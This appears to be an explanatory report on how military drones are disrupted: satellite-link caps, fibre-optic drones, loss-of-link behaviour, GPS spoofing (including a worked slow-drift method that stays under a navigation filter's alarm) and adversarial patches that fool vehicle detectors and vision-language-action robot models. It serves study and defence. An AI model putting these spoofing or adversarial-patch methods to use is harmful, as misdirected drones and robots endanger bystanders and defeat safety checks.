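Eight months later the same kind of switch worked against Ukraine. Overnight on 13 October, terminals on Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began disconnecting above 161 km/h. Ukrainian sources say terminals must work at 450 km/h or more to counter Russia's new jet-powered drones. ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026) reports that full speed returned on 24 October, when the defence ministry measured stable links above 400 km/h. The cap was back by mid-November.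 The Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* cites military sources who said on 27 November that the cap applied only over Russian-occupied territory, where it had caused extremely high drone losses on some missions and forced others to be cancelled.

It remains unclear who ordered this. According to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026), SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company had throttled the civilian service but that the US government controls Starshield. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had ordered the Starshield limits himself, and Reuters traced the October order to the White House. Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that. Fakti.bg's *Starlink issue in Ukraine* later reported that Ukraine's foreign minister said speed limits remained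 in place, while Rubio said he had checked and the system worked.

Ukrainian drone crews cannot easily replace Starlink. Many of their drones have hardware set up for it, and changing that hardware often means sending the drones back to the factory, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*. The substitutes also have drawbacks. Russia can jam mobile networks more easily, relaying through other drones delays the video, and HiSKY needs specialists on hand. In October, Ukrainian and Danish companies launched a test satellite for a network under Ukrainian control, but Telegraf reports that continuous coverage would take at least 100 satellites.

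### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic drone has no radio link to jam, because its commands and video travel through a cable, thinner than a fishing line, that it unwinds as it flies. Russia first used such drones on a large scale in August 2024 against Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region, who depended on a single supply road, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*.

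*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard by September 2026, up from about a fifth. The National Guard is only one branch of Ukraine's forces, but deliveries to the rest of the military rose too. Ukraine's procurement agency supplied 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025 and more than 92% as many, or at least 344,000, in under four months of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026).

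The cable limits what the drone can do. One leading Ukrainian model costs about $2,000 with a thermal camera, carries 1 kg and has 20 km of cable (Euromaidan Press, *No radio signal, no way to jam it*, 2026). It cruises at 60 km/h and can fly for 21 minutes, so a flight to the end of the cable uses nearly the whole battery. Other models reach 40 or 50 km. A Chinese company now sells reels of up to 100 km in Russia (Safronov, *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, 2026), but this does not prove that a drone can carry one into battle.

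A passing car, or even an animal, can break the fiber-optic cable, according to Roche, a correspondent in Ukraine. Soldiers told the think tank CEPA that the drones take a long time to prepare and that discarded cable wraps around vehicles' wheels (*A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*). Ukraine also relies on imports for key materials (Verzun, 2026, *Ukraine to simplify use of fiber-optic drones on front line*).

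To stop a fibre-optic drone, defenders have to destroy it, cut its cable or find its operator. Ukraine has supplied more than ten units with a turret that detects and tracks approaching drones and calculates their path. A soldier presses a button to authorise the shot. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* quotes the defence minister saying the turret can destroy fibre-optic drones. Russia has also used fibre-optic drones to attack jammers and clear the way for ordinary radio-controlled drones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's fiber-optic FPV drones on rise*.

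### Software that finishes the flight

The other answer to jamming is to let the drone fly the last part of the route by itself. The pilot flies it towards the target and marks the target on the video. Software on the drone then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers to keep it in view. If the jammer cuts the link 500 metres from the target, a drone flying at 60 km/h has to fly without the pilot for 30 seconds. Tracking the target for that long is a modest task for a computer, and it covers the stretch where a jammer on the target is strongest.

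*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, puts the success rate of drones with autonomous navigation at around 70 to 80%, compared with 10 to 20% without it. At those rates, an army needs on average five to ten drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. These figures are estimates from the war, not results from a controlled trial in which both kinds of drone attacked similar targets under similar jamming.

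Software can also let one pilot operate several drones. A source in Russia's defence industry told the state news agency TASS that Russian forces had tested this in combat, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. The drones fly by themselves until the pilot takes control of one. The pilot still needs a link to do this, and a jammer can cut that link.

### What a drone gives up with its link

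If a drone works without an operator link, an enemy has no link to jam, watch or enter and must attack something else the drone relies on, such as its satellite receiver or the software that recognises its target. Such a drone also has no pilot watching its video for signs of deception.

The army that launched the drone also loses the ability to change or call off the attack. According to Telegraf, a two-way connection on a long-range strike lets the operator send the drone around dense air defences, or pick a new target if an earlier drone has already destroyed the first. Without the link, the drone carries on even if its target no longer matters or civilians have since reached it, and the operator cannot correct a mistake noticed after the connection is lost.

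The effect of cutting the link depends on what the drone does when it loses contact. PX4, the open-source autopilot, lets the owner choose between several responses, including holding position, returning to its launch point and landing. These are sensible precautions against an accidental failure, but an enemy can trigger them with a jammer. A drone that lands may come down among enemy troops, while one that continues its attack is much harder for anyone to stop, including its owner.

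In 2012, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 required that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles, if they lost contact, select only targets that a person had already chosen. Under such a rule, a drone may finish an attack its operator began but may not start another, and the rule does not help an operator who wants to call off the first attack.

Some designs keep a low-capacity link so that the operator can abort the mission. An abort command needs far less capacity than video, so it can use a slower connection that hops over more frequencies and is harder to jam. The drone still has to authenticate the command, or an enemy could send it too. If the enemy jams the link completely, the operator can't recall the drone.

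### Is it worth taking over a drone?

A sceptic would say that seizing a robot is a poor choice in battle because jamming it or shooting it down is easier. A jammer can work on many models at once, and its user doesn't need to know whose they are. A takeover requires the right key or flaw for a particular model, and the maker can fix the flaw as soon as someone notices it. The $2,000 fibre-optic drone can fly for at most 21 minutes, which leaves little time to work out how to command it.

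The war supports this view. Ukraine's hackers spent months inside Russian accounts without gaining control of a drone, and Ukraine did more damage to the northern Shahed network by destroying its ground stations. The monthly drone losses that RUSI estimated occurred on a front full of Russian jammers. The militants who intercepted Predator video in 2009 could watch it live but could not fly the drones.

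Research has shown that attackers can enter weaker links. In *Exploring Security Vulnerabilities of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Rodday, Schmidt and Pras (2016) entered the link between a professional drone that a police force used and its operator, and sent the drone their own commands. The flaws in the Vision 60, a robot that armed forces use, would allow a similar attack. The Israeli company D-Fend Solutions sells equipment that it says takes over unauthorised drones and lands them. Police and airports have good reason to want this, because a drone that is shot down or jammed may fall on a crowd.

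These findings mostly concern commercial drones with known protocols and poor authentication, and armies fly many such drones. The sceptic's case is strongest for a single, cheap drone with an authenticated link and weaker for a fleet that shares one key, because one break-in could then give an attacker control of hundreds of machines. Secrecy may partly explain both the lack of public cases and the small number of published flaws in military robots.

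Jamming may also become less useful. Drones that rely on a cable or on-board software already give a jammer less to attack, which leaves defenders to shoot them down, deceive their sensors or find a flaw in their software. A software flaw would still work against a drone that no longer takes commands from its operator, provided the attacker could plant it before take-off or reach the drone through something it sensed in flight.

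## Sending drones off course with false satellite signals

A drone flying a long route without a pilot usually gets its position from navigation satellites. By faking the satellite signals, an enemy can send it off course without breaking into its command link or software. Ukraine has used this method to turn Russian attack drones away from its cities since 2024. In 2026, Ukrainian drones that had left their routes hit a power plant and a fuel depot in NATO countries, and governments still disagree about why.

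### How a receiver computes its position

The US Global Positioning System (GPS) and its Russian, European and Chinese counterparts work the same way. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. The drone's receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get the distance. A timing error of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

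The receiver's own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, which distorts every distance by the same amount. For each satellite i,

dᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb

dᵢ is the measured distance, x the receiver's position, sᵢ the satellite's position, c the speed of light and b the error of the receiver's clock. A position takes three numbers and the clock error is a fourth, so the receiver needs signals from four satellites.

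A one-dimensional example shows how this works and how it fails. Suppose a drone is on a straight line between two radio beacons 30 km apart, 12 km from beacon A and 18 km from beacon B. The signals take 40 and 60 microseconds to arrive. The drone's clock is 5 microseconds fast, so it measures 45 and 65. The difference is still 20 microseconds, which corresponds to 6 km. Only one point on the line is 6 km closer to A than to B, so the drone correctly places itself 12 km from A.

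Now an attacker imitates both beacons, so that A's signal seems to arrive one microsecond late and B's one microsecond early. The drone measures 46 and 64 microseconds, a difference of 18 microseconds, or 5.4 km, so it places itself at 12.3 km. This position is wrong by 300 metres, and the drone cannot detect the error from the two readings.

If the attacker delays both signals equally, the receiver still calculates the right position but gets the time wrong. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, warned that power grids, communications networks and financial trading centres are vulnerable to this attack because they use GPS mainly for the time.

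A receiver can usually pick up signals from more than four satellites and check whether the extra ones agree. This check catches one faulty satellite, but it fails against an attacker who imitates all of them, because the false arrival times can fit a single false position exactly. False readings in an attack on a power grid can get past the operator's check of its extra meters in the same way.

### Why civilian signals are easy to imitate

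Civil GPS is unencrypted and unauthenticated, according to Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*. Its format is public so that anyone can build a receiver, but the same information also lets people build transmitters.

The real signals are also very faint. The satellites orbit about 20,000 km up. A transmitter 20 km from the drone is a thousand times closer, so at equal power its signal arrives a million times stronger.

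Spoofing is still much harder than jamming, by orders of magnitude according to Shepard and colleagues. They estimated in 2012 that more than 100 university researchers could each build a sophisticated spoofer from scratch in a year, and wrote that mainly software-based research receivers had made spoofers significantly easier to develop. Building a crude spoofer that only confuses a drone takes much less skill.

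### Why a slow drift goes unnoticed

As well as using satellites, an autopilot can track its own movement by adding up the readings of its inertial sensors, but small errors in those readings also add up. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration, a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimated position off by ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. Satellite fixes vary by a few metres, but their errors do not accumulate.

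Most autopilots combine satellite fixes with inertial sensor readings using a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the drone's position from the inertial sensors, compares the prediction with the satellite fix, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the fix. If the gap between prediction and fix is too large, the autopilot can reject the fix and raise an alarm.

Suppose a simple filter receives a satellite fix every second, moves its position estimate a fifth of the way towards the fix each time, and sounds an alarm when the two are 50 metres or more apart. An attacker who suddenly moves the false position by 1.2 km sets off the alarm.

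An attacker can avoid detection by shifting the false satellite position by only 2 metres every second. The gap between that position and the drone's own estimate grows to 10 metres and then stays there, because the navigation filter removes a fifth of the gap each second, and a fifth of 10 metres is the 2 metres the attacker adds. A gap of that size looks like ordinary sensor error. If the false position drifts east, the autopilot steers west to compensate. After ten minutes the drone is 2 × 600 = 1,200 metres off its route, while its own estimate shows it on course.

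The defender needs a way to check the drone's position without satellites, such as matching landmarks seen by a downward camera to a stored map. If the drone does this once a minute, with the same alarm limit of 50 metres, the first check finds it 120 metres off course and triggers the alarm.

| False signal | Gap that the autopilot sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps by 1,200 m | 1,200 m | Alarm at once |
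| Drifts at 15 m/s | Passes 50 m after 5 seconds | Alarm after 5 seconds |
| Drifts at 2 m/s | Settles at 10 m | No alarm; 1.2 km off after ten minutes |
| Drifts at 2 m/s, camera fix every minute | 120 m at the first camera fix | Alarm after one minute |

The camera works better because it measures the whole accumulated error, while the filter measures only the part it has not yet absorbed. A camera fix every ten seconds would detect the same drift at 60 metres. The attacker could still keep the false position just under 50 metres from the true one, but then the drone would never be more than 50 metres off.

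Tightening the limit on the satellite check helps much less. With a 5-metre limit, the alarm would catch a drift of 2 m/s, but the attacker could slow the drift to just under 1 m/s and still add almost 600 metres of error in ten minutes. The normal jitter of satellite fixes would also set off the alarm constantly.

### The Texas tests

Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, of the University of Texas at Austin, tried this on a real drone on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited them. Their target was a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 drone about 1.5 metres long and similar to those police forces used. It hovered about 18 metres above the ground while their transmitter stood on a hilltop about 620 metres away.

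The false signals at first closely matched the real ones, then took over the receiver and indicated that the drone was moving, so the autopilot flew it the opposite way to compensate. In the last three demonstrations, the false signals indicated that the drone was rising, and it dropped.

That drop is the most useful result for designers because it shows that taking a vulnerable sensor out of one calculation is little help if the sensor still feeds another. The Hornet Mini took its height from an altimeter, not from satellites. But its filter used satellite readings of vertical speed to predict the next height, and the false data got in that way.

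The researchers achieved only short-term control. A safety pilot stood by to keep the drone from drifting out of control, and the spoofer's operator had to know the drone's true position to within metres at all times. Shepard and colleagues concluded that crashing a drone with a spoofer is easy but steering it precisely is hard. The trade site Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) described the target as an unprotected drone in ideal conditions. The drone was an unaltered standard product.

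Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, worked out the theory of open attacks and of covert ones that try to evade the drone's checks. In their field test, the drone developed navigation errors from which it could not recover. The Texas laboratory also took control of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean. At sea, a false drift can look like the effect of a slowly changing current.

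### The drone that landed in Iran

Iran's claim to have hijacked a far more advanced aircraft was one motive for the Texas work. In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone that the US Air Force operated for the CIA. It had come down near Kashmar, about 225 km inside Iran.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* gave Iran's version of the capture. An unnamed engineer working on the drone said that Iranian specialists had jammed its communications, which forced it onto autopilot. They then fed it false coordinates so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base in Afghanistan. The engineer said that the landing site and the base were at almost the same altitude, and that the difference of a few metres explained the damage to the drone's underside.

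US officials blamed a malfunction. One told Fox News that Iran's claim was "ludicrous" (*Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?*). NDTV's *The Beast Of Kandahar* reports that Pentagon officials suggested the drone might have lost its satellite link and drifted off course, and quotes an official who put the chance of a malfunction at 95%.

The best evidence for Iran's account is that the drone ended up in Iran nearly intact, which US officials could not explain at the time. The main reason to doubt it is that the RQ-170 should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely difficult to forge. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed the military signals and then forged civil ones, if the drone was programmed to switch to civil signals when it lost the military ones. Nobody has shown publicly that the RQ-170 was programmed this way.

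The Texas tests also weaken Iran's claim slightly. They showed that an attacker has to track a drone closely to control it, and the RQ-170 was built to be hard to track. The engineer's detail about altitude fits the damage, but someone could have come up with that explanation after seeing it.

Iran later unveiled several drones based on the RQ-170, including a copy called the Simorgh and a simpler version called the Saegheh, according to the defence publisher Janes. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone derived from the RQ-170 that had been launched from Syria. UNN's *US destroyed Iranian Shahed-171, created after capture of secret RQ-170 drone* (April 2026) reported that US strikes on Iran had destroyed another copy, and that experts had long doubted whether Iran could match the original's sensors, electronics and stealth. The copies confirm that Iran had an RQ-170 to study,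 but they don't show how it came down.

Iran made a similar claim in the 2026 war. A spokesman for its Revolutionary Guards said they had brought down seven small American MQM-170C drones and seized several almost intact by electronic warfare. Voice of Vienna's *Tehran Claims Catch of Seven US Drones Without Firing a Missile* noted that nobody had verified this independently.

### Redirected Shaheds

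There is much better evidence that Ukraine diverts Russian drones. On the night of 1 December 2024, Russia launched 110 Shaheds and decoys. Ukraine shot down 52 and listed 50 as "lost", meaning they neither reached their targets nor were shot down. In *Lost and spoofed*, a Euronews report, Vakulina compares this 45% share with 22% in an attack two months earlier, when 23 of 105 drones were lost.

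Some of the diverted drones flew into Belarus. The Belarusian Hajun Project, an independent monitoring group, counted 9 Russian drones entering the country in July 2024, 12 in August, 27 in September, 49 in October and 151 in November. Belarus sent up fighter jets, which the Institute for the Study of War took as a sign that Russia had not warned its ally.

John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, told Vakulina that Ukraine feeds the Shaheds false positions and changes those positions gradually. Making a drone turn straight back would be too obvious, which may be why many end up in Belarus instead of returning to Russia. Russia had fitted the drones with a jamming-resistant receiver called Kometa-M. Hardie said the receiver could detect attempts to jam it, but that spoofing was subtler.

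Ukraine's own count of "lost" drones includes those that broke down. The drones that entered Belarus in November were only about 6% of the more than 2,500 that Russia launched that month, so the figures do not show what happened to most of the missing ones. However, Belarus discouraged reports of crashes, so the monitors probably missed some.

The clearest sign of spoofing came from ordinary phones, when Ukrainians posted screenshots of map apps that placed them inside Russia or Belarus. Jamming alone would have left the phones without a position. A spoofer cannot easily mislead enemy drones without affecting other receivers in range. Ukraine's General Staff advised people to turn off automatic time updates during air alerts because the false signals could also disturb their phones' clocks.

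### The Baltic incidents of 2026

In March 2026 Ukraine stepped up its drone strikes on the region around St Petersburg and Russia's oil ports on the Baltic Sea. Some of the drones crossed into NATO members Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland. On 25 March one hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia. Two more crashed in Estonia six days later.

The most damaging incident followed on 7 May, when two drones entered Latvia from Russian airspace and struck a fuel depot at Rēzekne, 40 km from the border. They damaged four empty oil tanks, and nobody was hurt, according to *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026). French jets on NATO patrol took off, but nobody shot the drones down. Latvian officials first explained that they could not have guaranteed the safety of people on the ground, but the defence minister, Andris Sprūds,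 then said that the armed forces must shoot such drones down.

Prime Minister Evika Siliņa said that Sprūds had lost her trust and the public's. He resigned on 10 May, and Colonel Raivis Melnis of the Latvian army replaced him. The coalition government later fell. Hindustan Times attributes the collapse directly to the stray drones, while The Times, as summarised by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, calls the May incident one of the factors.

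NATO pilots then began shooting down drones. On 19 May a Romanian fighter destroyed one over central Estonia. On 8 June a French jet shot one down over Latvia, according to *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace. What Can be Done?* (2026) from the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. Latvian authorities said Russian electronic warfare had brought the drone there.

Overnight on 11 November, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states while Ukraine attacked the Russian port of Ust-Luga. One drone warning covered Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000 people (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026). NATO jets tried twice to shoot down a drone over Lithuania and failed (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). On 27 November, a drone briefly entered Latvia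 near Ludza. Latvia sent up an interceptor drone, and Estonia warned people in six southern counties (News, *Latvia, Estonia issue drone warnings amid reported attacks in Russia*, 2026).

At the start of December, Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, reported that 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonia on 12 days in 2026, most for only minutes. Six came down there, including the one that the Romanian pilot destroyed. ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026) quotes Herem comparing this number with the thousands of drones that had attacked Russian targets near Estonia over the same period, which puts the share that strayed below 2%. The count is a minimum, because Estonia's radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

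### Accident, jamming or a deliberate diversion

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed on 10 May that Ukraine launched the drones that hit Rēzekne, and nobody disputes this. No one has reported deaths from the stray drones. People disagree about why the drones left their routes.

Sybiha said Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted the drones. Höller calls this the strongest public confirmation yet that Moscow uses such a tactic, but Ukraine has an interest in this explanation, and Sybiha's statement included no technical evidence. The Turkish news agency Anadolu (2026) asked two Baltic analysts. Māris Andžāns, who directs a research centre in Riga, was certain that Russia had redirected the drones to press Ukraine to end its attacks around St Petersburg. Marek Kohv of Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security said only that diversion by electronic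 warfare was technically plausible, and that such cases were rare given the scale of Ukraine's strikes.

Russia says the Baltic states let Ukraine use their territory or airspace. On 19 May its foreign intelligence service alleged that Ukraine was preparing strikes from Latvia. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the next day that the military was working out a response. *Украинские дроны почти 40 раз нарушали воздушное пространство Эстонии* (Nikolaev, 2026), a report for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, reports that Russia's representative at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe has accused Estonia of lending its airspace for attacks. Ukraine and all three Baltic governments deny the accusations, and the Nordic and Baltic foreign ministers jointly called them fabricated.

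Herem was more cautious in his account than either side was in its statements. Ukraine told Estonia that it had not planned routes through Estonian airspace, and the wreckage contained no proof that it had. He listed human error, faulty settings and the electronic or physical effects of Russian air defence as possible causes. Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is not possible to prove a cause for each drone. He could not explain why the drone of 11 November reached Estonia after crossing Lithuania and Latvia.

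Russia could have caused most of these incidents without intending them. If jamming cuts off a drone's satellite signal and it steers by compass and airspeed, it cannot detect the wind. A steady crosswind of 36 km/h would carry it 36 km sideways in an hour, and the Rēzekne depot is 40 km from the border. Kohv said that jamming from Russian territory affects the whole Baltic Sea region. Russia has good reason to jam signals around the ports and refineries that Ukraine attacks, whether or not it cares where the drones end up.

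Deliberate diversion is also feasible, since Ukraine's handling of the Shaheds shows that a country can push drones roughly in a chosen direction without precise control. Former Latvian defence official Mārtiņš Vargulis told The Times that Russia may have learned that a few stray drones cause a lot of trouble at little cost and let it observe how NATO reacts. Poland and Lithuania have also warned that Russia may be keeping captured Ukrainian drones for a staged attack. But a motive doesn't prove that Russia diverted the drones deliberately, and the small share that strayed fits an accident as well as a campaign that Moscow wants to be able to deny.

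A recording of the radio signals along the border would show whether someone was broadcasting false positions or only noise. If a recovered drone's navigation log survived, jamming would appear as a loss of satellite fixes, and spoofing as a smooth record of a route the drone never flew. No government has published such a recording or log for a Baltic incident.

### Defences and their limits

Encrypted military signals are the strongest protection against forgery, because an enemy without the key cannot generate them. An enemy can still jam them, or record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late. A GPS expert told Wired, according to the US government technology site GCN (2013), that jamming could push an aircraft from the encrypted signal to the open one. Designers who let a drone fall back on the open signal, so that it keeps flying through ordinary interference, would therefore make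 it easier to spoof. An enemy can also get the keys from a captured drone.

Civil signals could carry a digital signature that lets a receiver verify where they came from. The schemes that Shepard and colleagues reviewed in 2012 checked each satellite's signal only once every five minutes. In that time, a drift of 2 m/s adds up to 600 metres. Europe's Galileo satellites have since begun to let receivers authenticate the data in their open signal. This stops an attacker from inventing the data, but not from rebroadcasting the real signal.

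The direction of a satellite signal is hard to fake, because genuine signals arrive from satellites spread across the sky, whereas one spoofer sends all of its signals from one place. A receiver with several antennas can work out a signal's direction by comparing how it reaches each antenna, and ignore signals from the wrong direction. According to GCN, this gives strong protection, but a coordinated attack can defeat it. The extra antennas also add cost and weight, which matters on a drone built to fly once.

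A receiver can also check for signals that are too strong, though a careful spoofer's signal needs to be only slightly stronger than the real one. It can check for distortion where the real and false signals overlap, but reflections from buildings and hills produce similar distortion, especially when the receiver is moving.

The camera in the defender's calculation works because checking one sensor against another does not depend on the radio signal. But the camera finds few landmarks over open sea, snow or cloud, and drones attacking Russia's Baltic ports fly near a lot of water. The camera's map may also be out of date. The alarm limit has to be wider than the camera's errors, so an attacker can falsify the drone's position by up to that limit without setting off the alarm. An attacker may also try to fool the software that recognises the landmarks.

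Shepard and colleagues recommended that US regulators require spoof-resistant navigation on civil drones above about 8 kg. A drone would pass if it withstood or detected four standard attacks in a laboratory. They also wanted a fallback mode for flying without GPS, because detecting an attack does not give the drone its correct position.

Deciding what a strike drone should do when it can't trust its satellite signals is as difficult as deciding what it should do when it loses its command link. If it is set to land, an enemy can bring it down on purpose by interfering with the signals. If it flies on using its inertial sensors, its position error grows every minute, and along the Russian border it may come down in another country.

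## Fooling the cameras and models that recognise targets

A drone may steer by camera when its satellite signals are unreliable, and a strike drone may use its camera to follow a target after jamming cuts its radio link. This gives attackers a reason to attack the software that interprets the images. They can mislead it by changing what is in front of the camera, without a transmitter or a stolen key.

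### How software finds a target in a picture

A digital image is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations, uses that grid to identify what the image shows. Its early stages respond to features such as edges and corners, and its later stages combine these into larger shapes such as a wheel or a gun barrel. The network learns these features during training, when an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until its outputs match the labels that people gave to many example pictures.

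A detector built this way draws boxes on the image and gives each one a label and a score from 0 to 1, such as "tank, 0.9". The software ignores boxes that score below a threshold. A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that a moving truck counts as one truck, and the drone or gun turret aims at the track. Trackers usually tolerate a few missed frames, so a pattern meant to hide a vehicle has to keep the vehicle's score below the threshold for many frames in a row.

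In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation for the US military research agency DARPA, Bastian (2025) gives two examples of such weapons: drones that identify a target on live video and then strike it, and ground-robot turrets that aim automatically. He warns that armed forces use AI-enabled systems without knowing the risks.

### Why small changes add up

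An adversarial example is an image x plus a change d that makes the model wrong. The attacker looks for the d that will

maximise L(f(x + d), y), with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

f is the model, y the correct label and L a measure of the model's error. The limit ε keeps the change to each pixel small.

A simple example shows why a small change can be enough to fool a model. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and the model multiplies each pixel by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens the others by 0.01. Each pixel lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1. If the total was 0.5, it becomes −0.5, and the usual formula for converting totals to scores gives 0.38 instead of 0.62, which is below a threshold of 0.5. A person would see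 no difference, because 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel out. It typically shifts the total by 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, a hundred times less than a change computed from the detector's weights. A detector can therefore work well with a grainy camera and still fail against such a change.

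An adversarial patch changes a few pixels a lot instead of all of them a little. In a simple model that adds up pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01, a patch that changes 400 pixels by 0.5 each shifts the total by 400 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2. From twice the distance, the patch covers only 100 pixels, and the shift falls to 0.5. Real networks are not simple sums, but patches on real vehicles also tend to weaken with distance.

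### What printing takes away

An attacker on the ground cannot edit the image inside the drone, so they have to put a pattern in the scene. A printer cannot reproduce every colour, the air and lens blur fine detail, and the drone sees the pattern from changing heights and angles in changing light. The attacker may also not know which model the drone runs.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured some of these drawbacks in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They designed decals for the flat top of a vehicle, using colours their printer could produce, and placed them in simulated overhead images. Their main target was software that labels every pixel as vehicle or background. Decals tailored to single images succeeded in all 24 images they chose. A single decal designed to work for every vehicle, height and position succeeded in 10.

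Height made the largest difference. When the camera was almost directly above, the decal succeeded in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres, 18% from 30 to 40 metres and 4% from 50 to 63 metres. It never succeeded when the camera was more than 60 degrees off the vertical. Knowing the model also helped. A decal made for one model succeeded more often on that model than an ordinary decal of the same size, by 15 percentage points, but by only 3 points on a similar model with a different main component.

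The decals succeeded against detectors that draw boxes in only 3% to 7% of cases. Ordinary markings of the same size, with no computed pattern, succeeded in 1% to 5%. Half to nine-tenths of the apparent success therefore came from simply having something on the vehicle. Studies that leave out this comparison can credit the pattern with an effect that a plain tarpaulin might have had.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed a decal, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances that matched their simulated heights. The decal did not fool the detector in any of the 21 pairs of photographs. A decal with a true success rate of 13.3% would still fail on all 21 pairs about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.133)²¹ ≈ 0.05), so the test rules out high success rates but not the 12.1% suggested by simulation. Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying the figure to full-size vehicles.

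### Patterns on real cars

Attacks look more effective in tests on full-size cars. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports tests of patterns on car roofs or on the ground around the cars, filmed from a building at a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. From the building, roof patterns cut the detector's average score for the car to between 20% and 34% of normal. From the drone, the scores ranged from 21% to 75% of normal.

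The detection threshold determines whether such a cut hides the car. If a car normally scores 0.9, a cut to 20% of that score leaves 0.18, and most systems would lose the car. A cut to 75% leaves 0.68, and the drone would keep tracking it.

Strips around the car worked best when the researchers pasted them into images, cutting scores by 86%, but on the street, printed strips did worse than printed patterns on the roof. A roof pattern moves with the car, while a strip on the road works only if the car, strip and camera line up as planned.

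Woo and Lee credit the printed results to a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so these may not be new measurements. The printed results also include no plain panel for comparison. In the digital tests, which did include one, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's accuracy from 56% to 20%, and the computed pattern cut it to 6%. The random pattern thus reduced accuracy by nearly three-quarters as much as the computed pattern did. It cut confidence scores by only 29%, compared with 73% for the computed pattern.

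In both studies the pattern's designers had full access to at least one of the models they attacked. An army would rarely have such access unless it recovered the software from a crashed drone, as Kuzyakin said his engineers had done with the Hornet. Shrestha and colleagues also cite Hartnett and colleagues, who printed patches for overhead detectors and concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier research suggested.

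### Robots that turn images straight into movement

Newer robots may have no separate detector to fool. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robot security and privacy, describes vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction such as "put the bottle in the pot" and output the robot's next movement. If the model misinterprets the image, the robot moves wrongly, and there is no intermediate list of labelled objects for anyone to check.

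In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could disrupt a robot controlled by such a model after seeing only the start of its task. Their method uses the first few camera frames to find the part of the scene that most affects the model. It then computes one fixed pattern that draws the model's attention away from the object named in the instruction and changes the arm's path.

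The robot failed 81% of simulated tasks when the pattern was based on 30 frames, and 59% when it was based on ten. These rates include any tasks the robot would have failed without the pattern. A second type of model failed 82% to 86% of the time with 30 frames.

The researchers also printed the pattern on an 18-centimetre square and stood it in front of a real robot arm. In 50 trials per condition, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle in a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a tiger figure from one bowl to another.

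These effects are much larger than those of the decals on overhead detectors, but the conditions favoured the attacker because the camera was fixed and close, and the pattern faced it. The method also needs information from inside the model, so it does not work on a robot whose software the attacker cannot examine. A blank card of the same size might have disrupted the arm to some extent, but Wang and colleagues did not report testing one.

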